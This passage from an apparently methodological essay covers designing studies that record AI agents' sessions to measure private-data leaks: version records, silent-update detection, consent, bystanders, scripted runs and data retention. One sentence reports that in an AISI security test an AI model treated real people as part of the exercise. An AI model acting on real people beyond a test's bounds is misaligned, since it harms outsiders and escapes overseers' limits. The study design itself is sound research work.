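Each record should include the model, the harness and browser versions, and the settings that affect what the agent can reach, such as its memory, permissions and connected accounts. These details are easy to lose, and Richards and colleagues found no model name for 25.3% of sessions in AgentLogs, the collection of public GitHub sessions. Each record should also include the recorder's version, since an improved detector will find more leaks even if the agents haven't changed. *GESIS Surf* stores the recording configuration and the version of the consent form with every record.

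The mix of products can shift during a study. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%, and the number of repositories more than tripled. Developers kept more of the agents' code in the later release, but this may reflect different products and developers as well as better agents. Reporting results separately for each product and version makes such a shift visible.

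Researchers can detect silent updates, which change no version number visible to the user, by repeating a fixed subset of tasks every week with the same invented patients and the same copies of websites. If the leak rate on these tasks changes while the recorded versions stay the same, a silent update is a likely cause. If the rate changes only on the live sites, the websites probably changed.

The core has to be large enough to detect changes from week to week. With 20 tasks each run ten times a week, a leak rate of 12% could differ by about six percentage points between two weeks by chance, even if all 200 runs were independent. Researchers can detect smaller changes only by combining several weeks of runs. When they find a change, they should analyse the panel's sessions before and after it separately, because an average over both periods would not describe either version.

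### Consent, bystanders and live websites

The consent form has to explain what an agent recorder captures, including pages the agent opened but the user never saw. The form used for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), a study of YouTube viewing, listed four types of data. Participants could stop at any time and ask the researchers to delete their data, and the browser extension removed itself when the study ended. Meyer, Basl and colleagues (2023) write in *Enhancing the ethics of user-sourced online data collection and sharing* that American research rules don't require researchers to check that participants understand such a form. Their project, the National Internet Observatory, presents one idea per screen, makes people pass a quiz before joining and regularly reminds them that they are taking part.

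Meyer and colleagues also warn that harmless data can become dangerous later. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, some U.S. states made it a crime to share information online about how to get an abortion, so records of earlier conversations created a legal risk that no consent form had mentioned. Health records from an agent study carry the same kind of risk, which is a reason to set a deletion date in advance.

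Recordings can also capture passwords. *What breach?* (2020) used data from a panel of home computers that recorded the form's address and a salted hash of the password each time someone entered one. Salted hashing mixes the password with extra data before scrambling it. Researchers can use these records to study where people enter passwords without holding the passwords themselves. Hashing protects a diagnosis less well, because anyone who obtains the salt can hash the few common diagnoses and look for a match. Hashes also don't show that "psoriasis" and "long-standing skin problem" may describe the same condition.

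A patient's inbox may contain a message from her sister about the sister's cancer, but the sister hasn't agreed to be studied. Meyer and colleagues note that ethics boards usually consider only the risks to participants. GESIS (2025) asks in its recruitment survey whether other people in the household share the computer. An agent recorder could go further by discarding other people's messages on the laptop itself and keeping only a count of how often the agent passed on information from them.

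Scripted runs can harm people outside the study. If an agent books a real appointment for an invented patient, a real patient can't have it. Researchers can stop the script before the final button, but then they miss whatever the agent would send afterwards. They can instead run the complete task on a copy of the website, or on the live site if the clinic agrees. They also need to limit which sites the agent can reach, because in AISI's security test Claude Mythos 5 treated real people as part of the exercise.

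The researchers should report leaks to the companies involved, as Ukani and colleagues did for every affected product. If a company fixes a leak during the study, the behaviour being measured changes, so the researchers should specify in the study plan which findings they will report immediately, such as an exposed password, and which can wait until the planned runs are complete. The recorder can warn a volunteer about a serious leak on the volunteer's own laptop, but it should also record the warning, which may change what they delegate next.

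### What to keep

Every way of protecting volunteers' records removes some evidence.

| Method | Example | What survives | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering on the device | GESIS | Domains for 96.0% of visits, full addresses for 52.8% and page contents for 49.9% | Page contents from the sites most likely to hold private data |
| Redaction | Bakopoulou and colleagues | The rest of the message, with a label for each type of data removed | The original values, so nobody can recheck a match |
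| Deleting all text | TraceLab | Timings, lengths and kinds of tool call | Any way to tell whether a message contained a diagnosis |
| Releasing only totals | Microsoft's study of Copilot sessions | Overall rates and averages | Any way to recount under a different norm |

GESIS uses a blocklist to filter out about 30,000 web hosts in categories such as private communication and personal finance. This removes little that a study of news reading needs. A similar filter that blocked patient portals and email would remove most of the sessions needed to answer the health question, so an agent recorder has to examine those pages on the laptop and send only its findings.

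Redaction keeps more context, but it tends to miss the same things as leak detection. Software that removes names, email addresses and access keys, as SWE-chat's does, may not flag "long-standing skin problem" as private. If the recorder also misses that phrase, the dataset will contain both an uncounted leak and the patient's unredacted words.

A fifth method is to keep the full records and restrict who can use them. The National Internet Observatory's data never leaves its servers, so approved researchers send their code there to run. The researchers can recheck old results and apply new norms, but volunteers have to trust the project with everything it collects, and a break-in could expose it all.

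For the health study, the researchers could keep every detail of the scripted runs, since those patients are invented. The volunteers' laptops could store encrypted full sessions for, say, 60 days and send the researchers only short records. The 60 days would give the researchers time to draw the sample for hand-labelling and ask each volunteer for specific sessions. If they discover a new kind of disclosure on day 90, they can search all the scripted runs for it, but only those volunteer sessions that were already released or were recorded in the past 60 days.
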